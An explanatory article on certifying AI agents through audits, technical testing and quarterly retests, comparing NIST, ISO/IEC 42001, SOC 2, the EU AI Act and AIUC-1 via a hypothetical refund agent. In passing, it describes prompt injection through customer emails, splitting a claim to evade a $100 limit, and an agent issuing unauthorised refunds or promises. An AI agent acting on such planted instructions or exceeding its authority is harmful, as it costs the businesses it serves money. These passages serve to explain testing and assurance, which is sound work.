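# Third-party certification of AI systems by audit, technical testing and repeated evaluation

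## What is being certified, and by whom?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. National building codes, for example, refer to performance standards for electrical panels and light fixtures, and outside certifiers check products against them. This kind of certification has largely replaced inspection by regulators for ready-to-use products over the last 40 years or so, according to the International Accreditation Service's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17065:2013* (2023), a course handbook for people who work in certification.

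Companies that sell AI systems have started to seek certificates too. Some certificates are based only on an auditor's examination of the company. Combined certification requires both an outside audit of the company's safeguards and technical tests of the AI system, which testers repeat while the certificate is valid.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop is thinking of buying a customer-service agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. This one reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The company that sells it, the vendor, built it on a language model that belongs to another firm. The shop refunds goods that customers send back within 30 days, and a member of staff has to approve any refund above $100. Before signing, the shop might want an outsider to check three claims:

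1. A refund policy exists. Someone has written it down, and someone is responsible for it.
2. The system enforces the $100 limit.
3. The agent rarely breaks the policy, either in ordinary use or under attack.

An auditor can check whether a policy exists by reading a document. Whether the system enforces the policy's limit depends on settings and code. The limit may be a hard check in the payment software or only a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model usually follows. Measuring how often the agent breaks the policy requires watching or testing it over many conversations.

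A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. Payment software that refuses everything above $100 will still let the agent refund $90 for a coat that never came back, or pay a $300 claim in four parts of $75. An attacker can also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the system reads, in this case an email, to make the agent act against the shop's wishes. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, lists prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, data leakage and made-up answers among the common risks of this work.

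### Tests, inspections, audits and certificates

The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), a glossary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A *test* determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. A tester might send the agent 500 refund requests that the policy forbids and count how many it pays. That count divided by 500 is a failure rate, the share of interactions of a stated kind in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Testing by people or programs that try to make the system fail is called red teaming.

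An *inspection* is an examination of an object to determine whether it conforms to requirements, which may be detailed or may be general and call for professional judgement. An inspector could open the agent's payment settings and check whether the limit is $100. In an *audit*, auditors gather information about an object and evaluate it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. Auditors of the refund agent would read the policy, interview the staff responsible for it, check a sample of past refunds and ask who can change the limit. Auditors focus much of their attention on controls, the safeguards that an organisation says it operates, such as an access limit, an output filter or a review step.

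Someone has to draw a conclusion from the evidence that audits, tests and repeated evaluations produce. ISO/IEC calls the resulting statement that an object fulfils its requirements an *attestation*, and the type of attestation depends on who makes it. A vendor's attestation about its own agent is a *declaration*. An attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the agent, is a *certification*. *Accreditation* is a third party's statement that a certifier, auditor or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in the particular work it does. An outside consultant hired to run the vendor's internal audits under the vendor's control is not a third party.

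*Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC guide for bodies that set up certifications, distinguishes a laboratory's finding of pass or fail, which applies only to the items tested, from a certificate, which can cover the whole object. This difference matters a good deal for AI. If a laboratory tests an agent on 500 conversations, its report covers only those conversations, while a certificate for the agent also covers conversations that nobody has had yet. Certifying the agent therefore requires an inference from the tested conversations to the rest, and the strength of that inference depends on how the testers chose the 500.

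### Who makes which statement to whom

The rules for certification form a *scheme*, which sets out what may be certified, the requirements and the method for checking them. The scheme owner, which may be a regulator, a trade association, a consumer organisation or the certifier itself, writes and maintains these rules and decides how detailed to make them. A rule such as "test the agent for improper refunds" leaves each certifier to pick its own tests, so two certificates under the same scheme may rest on quite different evidence. Very detailed rules make certificates comparable, but as ISO/IEC notes in the draft guide, they can limit which objects the scheme fits and slow its improvement.

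| Party | Statement it makes | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | The requirements, and how to check them | Certifiers, vendors, buyers |
| Vendor | A description of the agent and its controls; sometimes a declaration that they meet the requirements | Certifier, buyers |
| Test laboratory | A test report on the interactions it ran | Certifier or vendor |
| Auditor | An audit report on the controls it examined | Certifier |
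| Certifier | A certificate that the agent meets the requirements | Vendor, and through the vendor its buyers |
| Accreditation body | A finding that a certifier, auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial | Everyone who relies on their work |
| Buyer | None, unless it runs checks of its own | Itself |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. A certifier often employs its own auditors, and it may run the tests itself or buy them from a laboratory. When a program runs the tests automatically, as is common for AI, ISO/IEC treats the person or organisation that created the tool or is responsible for its use as indirectly performing the assessment.

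The International Accreditation Service's handbook divides a certifier's work into five steps. The vendor *applies*, and the two sides agree on the scope, meaning the exact system, version, tools, data flows and uses that the certificate will cover. The certifier *evaluates* the agent through tests, inspections and audits. Someone independent of that evaluation *reviews* the evidence, and the certifier then *decides* whether to grant the certificate. If the scheme requires *surveillance*, the certifier makes further checks during the certificate's life and may then leave the certificate in force, suspend it or withdraw it.

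Buyers tend to give a certificate's scope less attention than it deserves. If the vendor had its agent certified with the $100 limit switched on, the certificate is no evidence of how the agent behaves in a shop that switches the limit off or connects the agent to a second payment tool.

The same handbook also divides responsibility between the vendor, which must meet the requirements, and the certifier, which must obtain enough objective evidence for its decision. The certificate conveys assurance that the agent meets the requirements, but ISO/IEC adds that this assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. A shop that loses money because of a certified agent would have to seek compensation under its contract, or under a warranty or insurance policy if it has one.

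Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess the certifier, not the agent. A shop that sees "accredited" on a certificate therefore learns something about the people who did the checking, but nothing directly about how the agent handles refunds.

### Management systems, products and people

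Certificates also differ in what they certify, which buyers can easily get wrong. A *management system* is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work, such as information security or AI development. A certificate for the vendor's management system supports the claim, for example, that the vendor assigns responsibility for refund errors, keeps records of them and reviews them on a schedule. A *product* certificate covers the agent itself. A certificate for a *person*, such as an engineer who tests software for security flaws, covers that person's competence.

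The evidence depends on what is being certified. For management systems, the table of typical schemes in the ISO/IEC draft guide lists only an audit. For products, processes and services, it lists audit, design review, evaluation, inspection and testing. For people, it lists examination and assessment. A vendor could therefore hold a valid management-system certificate while its agent overpays one customer in ten, as long as the vendor runs its routines as the standard requires.

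People often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and technology companies. The group wanted certification experts to write joint rules for a single AI certificate that would apply to a specific product but include important features of management-system certification. It reasoned that systems built on generative AI contain substantial unknowns, so the vendor's way of handling risk matters, but that the risks also depend heavily on the particular use. Both reasons apply to the refund agent. Tests will miss some failures, which the shop must rely on the vendor to notice and fix. But even a vendor with excellent routines may have an agent that can be tricked into paying by a cleverly worded email.

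### From a single test to continuing checks

Certifiers were combining the two kinds of evidence long before AI agents existed. ISO/IEC 17067, *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of product certification and guidelines for product certification schemes* (2013), sorts product certifications into types. In every type, the certifier selects what to examine, gathers evidence, reviews it, decides whether to certify the product, and issues a statement. The types differ mainly in what happens afterwards.

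In Type 1a, the simplest type, the certifier has one or more samples tested and certifies the design they represent. The certificate does not cover units made later. For software, a certificate for the version tested in March would not cover a new version running in June. Type 1b covers a whole batch, based on either a sample from it or every unit in it. Neither type includes surveillance.

In types 2, 3 and 4 the certifier keeps taking samples. Under type 2 it takes them from the open market, which can reveal damage done in distribution, but by then customers have the goods. Under type 3 it takes them from the factory, so it may find a serious fault before the goods are widely distributed, and it also assesses the production process from time to time. Type 4 allows samples from either place or both, and also includes assessment of the process. In AI, testing the vendor's own copy of the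 refund agent is roughly like sampling at the factory, while testing the agent as the shop has set it up is roughly like sampling from the market. The latter would catch a limit that the shop had misconfigured, though perhaps after some customers had already profited from it.

Type 5 adds the producer's management system. The certifier tests samples at the outset and keeps taking samples from the factory, the market or both. It also assesses the production process, audits the management system, or both. If surveillance includes management system audits, the certifier must also carry out an initial one. ISO/IEC describes a model of this type as "often used and well-tried". Type 6 covers services and processes. The certifier periodically audits the management system and assesses the service as the provider delivers it.

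Combined certification of AI belongs with these last two. An agent that the vendor runs on its own servers looks more like a service than a manufactured product, so a "sample" of it is a set of interactions. Certification still consists of initial tests, an audit of the producer, and then surveillance that includes new tests. This is stricter than type 5 requires, because a type 5 scheme may assess only the production process and not the management system. AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 for AI agents, follows this pattern. According to Fin, its certificate lasts 12 months on condition that the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. It also includes an audit of operational controls, and the certification body BSI is one of the auditors.

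ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is a draft standard for people who design certifications of AI systems. A joint working group of the AI and conformity-assessment committees is responsible for it. The German accreditation body DAkkS, which is helping to develop the text, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067.

### Where AI strains the pattern

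The refund agent may pass a test on Monday and fail the same test on Tuesday, whereas a light fixture that passes on Monday will pass again unless it is damaged. Language models commonly produce their output partly by chance, so the same email can lead to a refusal once and a payment the next time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report lists such probabilistic results among the features of AI that fit poorly with established certification, because one trial does not show what the system will do.

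The inputs are open-ended too. An electrical standard can specify the voltages and temperatures a panel must withstand, but nobody can list every email that customers or attackers will write. Testers have to choose a sample, and attackers can send emails that the testers didn't try.

Vendors revise software continually. Drawing on cybersecurity, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, notes that a constantly changing product is difficult to certify and that a more detailed certification may hold for a shorter time. In the draft guide, ISO/IEC lets each scheme decide how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. It is fairly clear whether a new model of light fixture needs one, but not whether a refund agent does after its vendor rewords two lines of its instructions.

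Some of the changes may come from another company, which owns the underlying model. That company trained the model for general purposes and may be unwilling to show an auditor how. When the agent wrongly pays out, the cause might lie in the model, the vendor's instructions to it, the payment tool or the shop's own settings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group found in 2024 that the field had no well-developed description of who is responsible for each layer, or whom an auditor should ask to verify a given claim. The group contrasted this with cloud computing, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published such a description in 2011.

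## How does this differ from governance frameworks that rest on documents?

The refund agent's vendor has ways to reassure the shop besides a combined certificate. It might say it follows the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or provide a SOC 2 report from an accountant. In Europe, it might point to the conformity assessment in the AI Act. These frameworks are mostly document-based, meaning their evidence is mainly policies, records and interviews rather than measurements of how the AI system behaves.

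### Rules, controls and behaviour

The shop's three claims are about a *rule* (the refund policy), a *control* (the $100 limit) and the agent's *behaviour* (how often it breaks the policy).

An agent can behave badly even when there is good evidence that a rule exists and its control works. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a quarter and wrongly pays 200 of them, all below $100 and averaging $60. The shop loses $12,000. An auditor checking the approval rule picks 25 refunds above $100 and finds a staff member's approval on every one. The policy exists and the control worked, but the sample couldn't have contained any of the 200 errors, because refunds that small don't need approval.

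### The NIST framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework has four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and assigning responsibility, *maps* by working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by deciding which to treat first and acting on that decision. NIST lists outcomes that the organisation should reach under each function. Under *measure*, for example, the organisation should have evaluated the system's security and resilience and documented the result. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which includes red teaming among its suggested actions.

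An organisation that takes the framework seriously will therefore do a lot of testing. However, NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. Each organisation picks its own metrics and decides how much risk it can tolerate. If the refund vendor says that its agent "aligns with" the framework, that is the vendor's own declaration. The vendor may have run 10,000 simulated attacks or only held two meetings and filled in a spreadsheet. The shop can find out only by asking for the records.

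### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system and does lead to a certificate. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the steps from the perspective of Schellman, an audit firm.

The vendor first defines the scope of the management system and its own role, for example whether it produces AI systems or only uses them. It then assesses the risks of its AI and the effects the AI could have on people and society. Based on these assessments, it selects controls from a list in the standard and records its choices in a *statement of applicability*.

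The audit has two stages. In stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditors read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and the statement of applicability, and they meet the people who run the management system. They check whether the vendor has designed the management system properly and is ready for the full audit. Stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later. If more than six months pass between the stages, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

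In Stage 2, which takes from three to nine days or more, auditors check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They look at how it monitors its AI, whether it audits itself, whether senior managers review the results and whether anyone corrects the problems. Tamura describes this as "testing", but the auditors are testing the management system, through more documents and more meetings. A successful vendor gets a three-year certificate. Auditors return every year for about a third as long as the first audit took, and they often check only a sample of the controls.

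The standard does cover technical testing. One of its listed controls requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. An auditor who visits the refund vendor would expect to see a test plan and some results. But the vendor writes the plan and chooses the criteria. If it required 95% of refund decisions to be correct, and recorded who decided this and why, it could hold a valid certificate while its agent gets one decision in twenty wrong. The certificate means that the vendor manages its AI as the standard requires, within the stated scope.

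So a lot depends on the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, recommend particular solutions to them, or carry out their internal audits. It may not do any of this work under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment". It also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the turnover of the clients it certifies.

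The rules on competence are fairly demanding. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing. Knowledge of the technical area, which for the refund agent might be language processing in retail, can be spread across the team. The team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people to the part of the management system responsible. Whoever reviews the team's report and decides on the certificate needs similar knowledge.

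India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has turned these rules into a form for certifiers seeking accreditation, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The certifier lists which of its documents covers each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark yes or no, so this step of the certifier's accreditation also rests on documents.

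ISO/IEC 42006 also allows combined certification. According to ISO, a certifier that runs a scheme for products or services can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence to avoid repeating checks. The certifier would still have to evaluate the product.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 comes from accounting. Companies that process other people's data have long bought SOC 2 reports to show business customers that their systems are in order. A licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria written by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (roughly, whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to include.

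The difference between the two types of report matters to a buyer. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three months to a year. It also lists the accountant's tests of each control and any exceptions found.

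Strictly speaking, neither is a certificate. Control Institute's glossary entry *Attestation Standards* explains that the accountant expresses an opinion on the controls in scope for the stated period and does not guarantee that there are no security problems. (Accountants call this an "attestation" report, using the word more narrowly than ISO/IEC does.) The opinion can be qualified, which means that something was materially wrong. A vendor with a qualified report can still truthfully tell the shop that it "has a SOC 2", so the shop needs to read the opinion and the exceptions.

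A Type 2 report may offer the best evidence in this group about the $100 limit. If the limit is a hard check in the payment software, the accountant can inspect the setting, try a refund of $101 and review the record of changes. One attempt may be enough, because ordinary software that blocks $101 today will block it tomorrow unless somebody alters it. If the limit is only a sentence in the language model's instructions, one blocked refund is very weak evidence that the model will block the next one.

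The AICPA's criteria come with *points of focus*, which are characteristics to consider when judging whether controls meet a criterion. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, notes that a company's controls do not have to address every point. The company and its accountant decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

This affects how much to expect from the AICPA's current revision of its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA's October 2026 draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), the handling of training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they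 will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and accountants may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also asked for comments on the separate criteria for how a company describes its system in the report, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026).

The revision would help by making it harder for a vendor of AI agents to get through an examination without anyone mentioning prompt injection. But if points of focus stay as flexible as they are now, a vendor could still have no control for some of them. Where it does have one, the accountant will examine that control. If the vendor filters incoming emails for hidden instructions, for example, the accountant can confirm that the filter was on from January to June and that someone looked at its alerts, but the shop would not learn from the report what share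 of hidden instructions got past the filter. The AICPA itself has moved to supplement SOC 2 through a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reported the offering in October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* is a law that requires conformity assessment only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs, rates people's credit or identifies them remotely by their bodies or faces. A refund agent is not classed as high-risk, so its vendor mainly has to make sure that customers know they are dealing with a machine. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent might well be assessing their creditworthiness, which would make it high-risk.

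The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, govern its data, keep logs and technical documentation, arrange for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also test the system's behaviour against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. Who checks these tests depends on the route to conformity under Article 43.

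Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the requirements, with no outside body involved. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the result is a declaration, not a certification, though the CE mark may look like an outside body's approval. Most uses on the high-risk list, including education, employment and credit, follow this route.

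The alternative is assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess providers' quality management systems and technical documentation. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. This is the closest to combined certification of everything described so far. The main gap is that a notified body need not run its own tests if it finds the provider's good enough.

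This route matters mostly for biometric systems. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment.

A system that conforms to harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, and the others, including those on accuracy and robustness, are still in development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide the presumption, because only harmonised standards do.

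The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved its deadlines. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The shop should be wary if a vendor calls its refund agent "AI Act certified". Conformity assessment is not yet compulsory for high-risk systems, and a plain refund agent will not need it even when it is.

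### The refund agent under each framework

The table sets the shop's three claims against each framework. The rows for the AI Act imagine that the agent has become high-risk.

| Framework | Does a refund policy exist? (rule) | Did the $100 limit operate? (control) | How often does the agent break the policy? (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Vendor's word, unless it shares records | Vendor's word, unless it shares records | Only the vendor's own tests, if it ran and shares them |
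| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if in scope | Partly, from records and interviews | No outside measurement; auditors may read the vendor's tests |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes, if in scope | No; design only, on one date | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes, if in scope | Yes, for the stated period, if the limit is among the controls examined | No |
| AI Act, internal control | Vendor's own finding | Vendor's own finding | Vendor's own tests |
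| AI Act, notified body | Yes | Partly, from documentation and audits | Vendor's tests, which the notified body reviews and may add to |
| Combined certification | Yes | Yes, if the audit covers it | Yes, for the kinds of request in the tests |

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can be more demanding than the table suggests. A good auditor who knows AI well would ask to see the vendor's test results and, if they were poor, ask what the vendor was doing about them. This probably makes some certificates worth much more than others, but the shop cannot tell from the certificate how hard the auditor pressed. Even a good auditor is still reading results from tests that the vendor designed, ran and marked. Combined certification takes at least some of that control away from the vendor.

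### What documents establish better than tests

Emailing the agent won't reveal several things the shop should care about, the clearest of which is incident response. Suppose that at two o'clock on a Sunday morning the agent starts refunding everyone who asks. Someone has to notice, have the authority to switch it off and know how to do it. A tester who sends 500 refund requests doesn't learn whether such a person exists. An auditor can ask for the on-call rota, read the report on the last incident and interview the engineer who dealt with it.

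An agent's answers don't show how its vendor handles customers' data. The agent could process every refund correctly while the vendor keeps customers' emails forever and lets any employee read the names, addresses and other personal details in them. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends controls including role-based access, encryption, the use of approved datasets only, secure destruction of data that is no longer needed, and logs of who used what. An auditor can check all of these from settings and records.

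The value of a behavioural test depends partly on who may approve a release, a control that the test cannot examine. If any engineer can rewrite the agent's instructions without approval, last month's test results may no longer describe the agent in use. The results remain informative for longer when two named people have to approve each change and someone reruns the tests before it goes live.

Interviews also reveal policies that exist only on paper. The refund policy may require a supervisor to review every refund above $100. An auditor who asks the supervisor about this might learn that the requests arrive 200 at a time and that the supervisor clicks "approve all", while the records would show only 200 approvals.

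A management system also covers more than a test, which examines one agent in one configuration. Good routines apply to everything the vendor builds within the certificate's scope, including future agents. Only studies of outcomes can show whether vendors with certified routines have fewer failures.

### What a behavioural test adds

A behavioural test gives the shop a failure rate, say 3%, which it can compare with the losses it is willing to accept, its own staff's error rate or the result for last quarter's version. A policy document can set 3% as the maximum, but the shop needs a test to know whether the agent stays below it.

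Tests can also cover events that haven't happened yet and so don't appear in any records. If a new vendor's logs show no successful prompt injections in six months, its agent may be robust, or it may not have been attacked yet, and an auditor can't easily tell which from the logs. A tester can send the agent malicious emails and see how it responds.

A third advantage of testing is that it can find problems in how the parts work together. An auditor who reviews the model, its instructions, the payment tool and the shop's settings one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Yet when the agent pays a $300 claim in four parts of $75, the per-payment limit works as designed, and no record shows a failed control. A tester who tries to get $300 out of the agent without approval would find the problem, and the vendor could then set the limit per order instead.

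The most important reason, though, is specific to AI. In ordinary software, a programmer turns the refund policy into code, and another programmer can read the code to see if it matches. No one wrote down how a language model will respond to a sad story about a late grandmother's coat. The model learned its tendencies in training, and the vendor's engineers may be mistaken about them. If they are, an auditor who interviews them and reads everything they have written will be mistaken too. A document-based framework that works reasonably well for a payroll program therefore leaves out more when the product is an AI agent.

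Checking a vendor's fix involves both documents and tests. Once the vendor has changed the limit to apply per order, an auditor can confirm the new setting in a few minutes. But someone has to test the agent again to find out whether it can still be persuaded to pay the same customer under two order numbers.

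## How does AIUC-1 work from application to renewal?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. Its founders came from the AI company Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety and METR. AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents.

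An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific AI system or product, so the refund vendor would apply to have its agent certified. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry in a public register of security credentials, describes the evidence as quarterly red teaming and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls.

### Scoping and gap assessment

The process starts with scoping. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, defines the agent or product, identifies the people with a stake in it and reviews the system's architecture. For the refund agent, this would mean listing the underlying model, the vendor's instructions to it, the tools for payments and order look-up, and the settings a shop can change.

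A vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning the one that decides most for itself, sees the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if it failed. This description comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop AIUC-1. The audit firm Schellman publishes it in the same words, so the two count as one source. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who writes about compliance, notes that vendors have discretion over the scope. The refund vendor might submit the agent with the $100 limit switched on and leave out an optional tool that issues store credit. The certificate would still be valid, but it would be less useful to a shop that uses store credit.

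The next step is a gap assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team reviews the vendor's policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures, sets up the technical environment, and then works with the vendor to close the gaps. Suppose the team finds that the vendor has no written plan for a mass refund error and that the $100 limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions. The vendor could write the plan in an afternoon, but its engineers might need a week or two to move the limit into the payment software.

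This help probably makes certified agents better. It also involves AIUC more closely with its clients than ISO/IEC 42006 allows for certifiers of AI management systems. Those certifiers may not recommend particular solutions to the companies they certify.

### Evidence, testing and the certificate

After scoping, Fin lists three more stages: evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. The vendor gathers documents and records showing that it meets each requirement, testers try to make the agent fail, and the auditor writes up the findings. Fin says the whole process takes 4 to 10 weeks, while the Cloud Security Alliance estimates around 4 to 8 weeks for most organisations. A vendor that has to build new safeguards will probably need the longer end of these ranges.

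The requirements fall into six domains. The January 2026 version has 49 controls across them, according to *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary by LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems.

| Domain | A question it raises about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Could the agent show one customer's address to another? |
| Security | Can an attacker make it pay by hiding instructions in an email? |
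| Safety | Could it insult a customer or give dangerous advice about a faulty heater? |
| Reliability | Does it invent refund terms, or use the payment tool when it shouldn't? |
| Accountability | Who acts when the agent fails, and what is that person supposed to do? |
| Society | Could someone use it to help with a cyberattack or other large-scale harm? |

Much of this overlaps with frameworks the vendor could have used instead. In a joint announcement with AIUC, KPMG (2026) describes AIUC-1 as putting into practice ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and OWASP's widely used list of security risks for language models. The certificate doesn't replace any of them. For instance, AIUC-1 isn't one of the AI Act's harmonised standards.

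### A requirement that documents can meet

Under AIUC-1's accountability requirements, the vendor must document a failure plan for agent outputs that significantly harm customers and assign people to be accountable for it, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint. A separate plan for privacy and security breaches must set out how the vendor will notify those affected and remedy the breach, with help from lawyers, public relations advisers or insurers as needed.

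The refund vendor could meet the second requirement with a plan a few pages long. The plan might name the engineer who can disconnect the agent from customer data, the manager who decides whether to tell customers, and the law firm the manager should call. An auditor would read the plan and could ask whether the people it names still work at the company. If the engineer had left and nobody had updated the plan, a short interview would reveal this.

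A written plan is only moderate evidence of a good response, though. A vendor that has rehearsed its plan outside working hours is better prepared than one that has only filed it, so it makes sense for an auditor to ask about rehearsals.

### A requirement that needs outside testing

Requirement D004, in the reliability domain, covers *tool calls*. A tool call is the step in which an agent uses another piece of software, such as the payment system. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces the requirement in an unofficial copy of the standard, which may predate the later revisions of 2026. The vendor must appoint expert third parties to evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months. They have to look for three kinds of failure, which for the refund agent might be:

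- an unauthorised action, such as refunding a coat that the customer never sent back;
- access to restricted information, such as another customer's order history;
- a decision outside the agent's job, such as promising a customer a year of free delivery.

D004 is mandatory for agents with the standard's "automation" capability. It presumably doesn't apply to a chatbot that only answers questions, but D002 does, because it covers systems that generate text or speech. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, D002 requires quarterly outside testing for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The refund agent writes emails and moves money, so both requirements apply to it.

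The evidence for D004 is a report on the tool-call tests. The vendor must choose assessors with the technical skills to test for the relevant risks, and keep records of their qualifications and independence. The scope and methods of the tests must be based on a risk taxonomy, a structured list of the ways the system could do harm. If the list includes "refund above the approval limit" but leaves out a customer who splits one large claim into four small ones, the testers may never try splitting a claim.

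The auditor therefore receives one document for each requirement: the failure plan, which sets out what the vendor intends to do, and the test report, which describes what the agent did when outsiders tried to make it misbehave.

D004's main sentence requires an evaluation but sets no maximum failure rate. A companion requirement, which CompliancePoint also lists, requires the vendor to have safeguards that prevent unauthorised tool calls. Read literally, "prevent" would mean a failure rate of zero, which is an unrealistic standard for a language model facing inventive attackers. Someone has to decide whether 2 improper refunds in 500 attempts are acceptable, and whether it matters if those refunds were for $90 or $9,000.

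### What the published test counts count

Companies that pass tend to report the number of tests. KPMG announced in August 2026 that aIQ Capture, its AI agent platform for collecting and organising knowledge within organisations, had undergone more than 900 technical tests. They covered hallucinations, conversations in high-risk domains, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios meant to challenge the agent. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, cited "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" in its certification announcement, as quoted in AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki page.

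The higher count for UiPath's product doesn't show that testers examined it twice as thoroughly. A "test" might be one message or a conversation of 20 messages, and a "scenario" might be a situation that the testers tried once or ten times. The two products also do different things, so nine hundred tests of a platform for organising knowledge might include none in which an agent could give away money.

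A total also hides how the testers divided it up. Suppose the refund agent goes through 900 tests, of which 60 are prompt injections. Nine of the injections succeed and the agent passes everything else. Its overall failure rate is 1%, which sounds rather good, but its failure rate under prompt injection is 15%. A shop that accepts emails from strangers should care much more about the second figure. (How much confidence 60 tests can support is a statistical question of its own.)

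KPMG's announcement gives no failure rate for any category and no pass mark, and it doesn't name the tester or the auditor. A reader can conclude that the results were good enough for a certificate but can't tell how good they were. The announcement is marketing, so the audit report is a better source. A shop about to let an agent spend its money should ask the vendor for that report and for the latest test results, broken down by type of attack. A vendor with good results has a strong reason to share them, at least under a confidentiality agreement.

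### Retests and renewal

If the refund agent's 12-month certificate starts on 1 March, testers should re-examine the agent by 1 June, 1 September and 1 December under the three-month rule. The certificate expires at the end of February unless the vendor goes through another review of its controls and renews it.

Test results are therefore updated more often than the evidence about controls. In late November, the latest test results should be less than three months old, while the evidence about controls may date from February. If, in April, the vendor stopped requiring two people to approve each change, the quarterly tests could easily miss it. The annual review should catch it, but not until ten months later.

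Requiring tests every three months is also weaker than requiring the agent to pass them. Suppose that in the September tests, a new kind of email gets the agent to pay out 12 times in 100. The certificate might then stay in force, be suspended or be withdrawn, and the outcome matters a great deal to a shop that bought the agent in August. Before signing, a shop should find out how many failures trigger a suspension, how long the vendor has to fix them, and whether anyone would tell existing customers. It can also set its own terms in the contract, such as requiring the vendor to report any failed retest within five working days.

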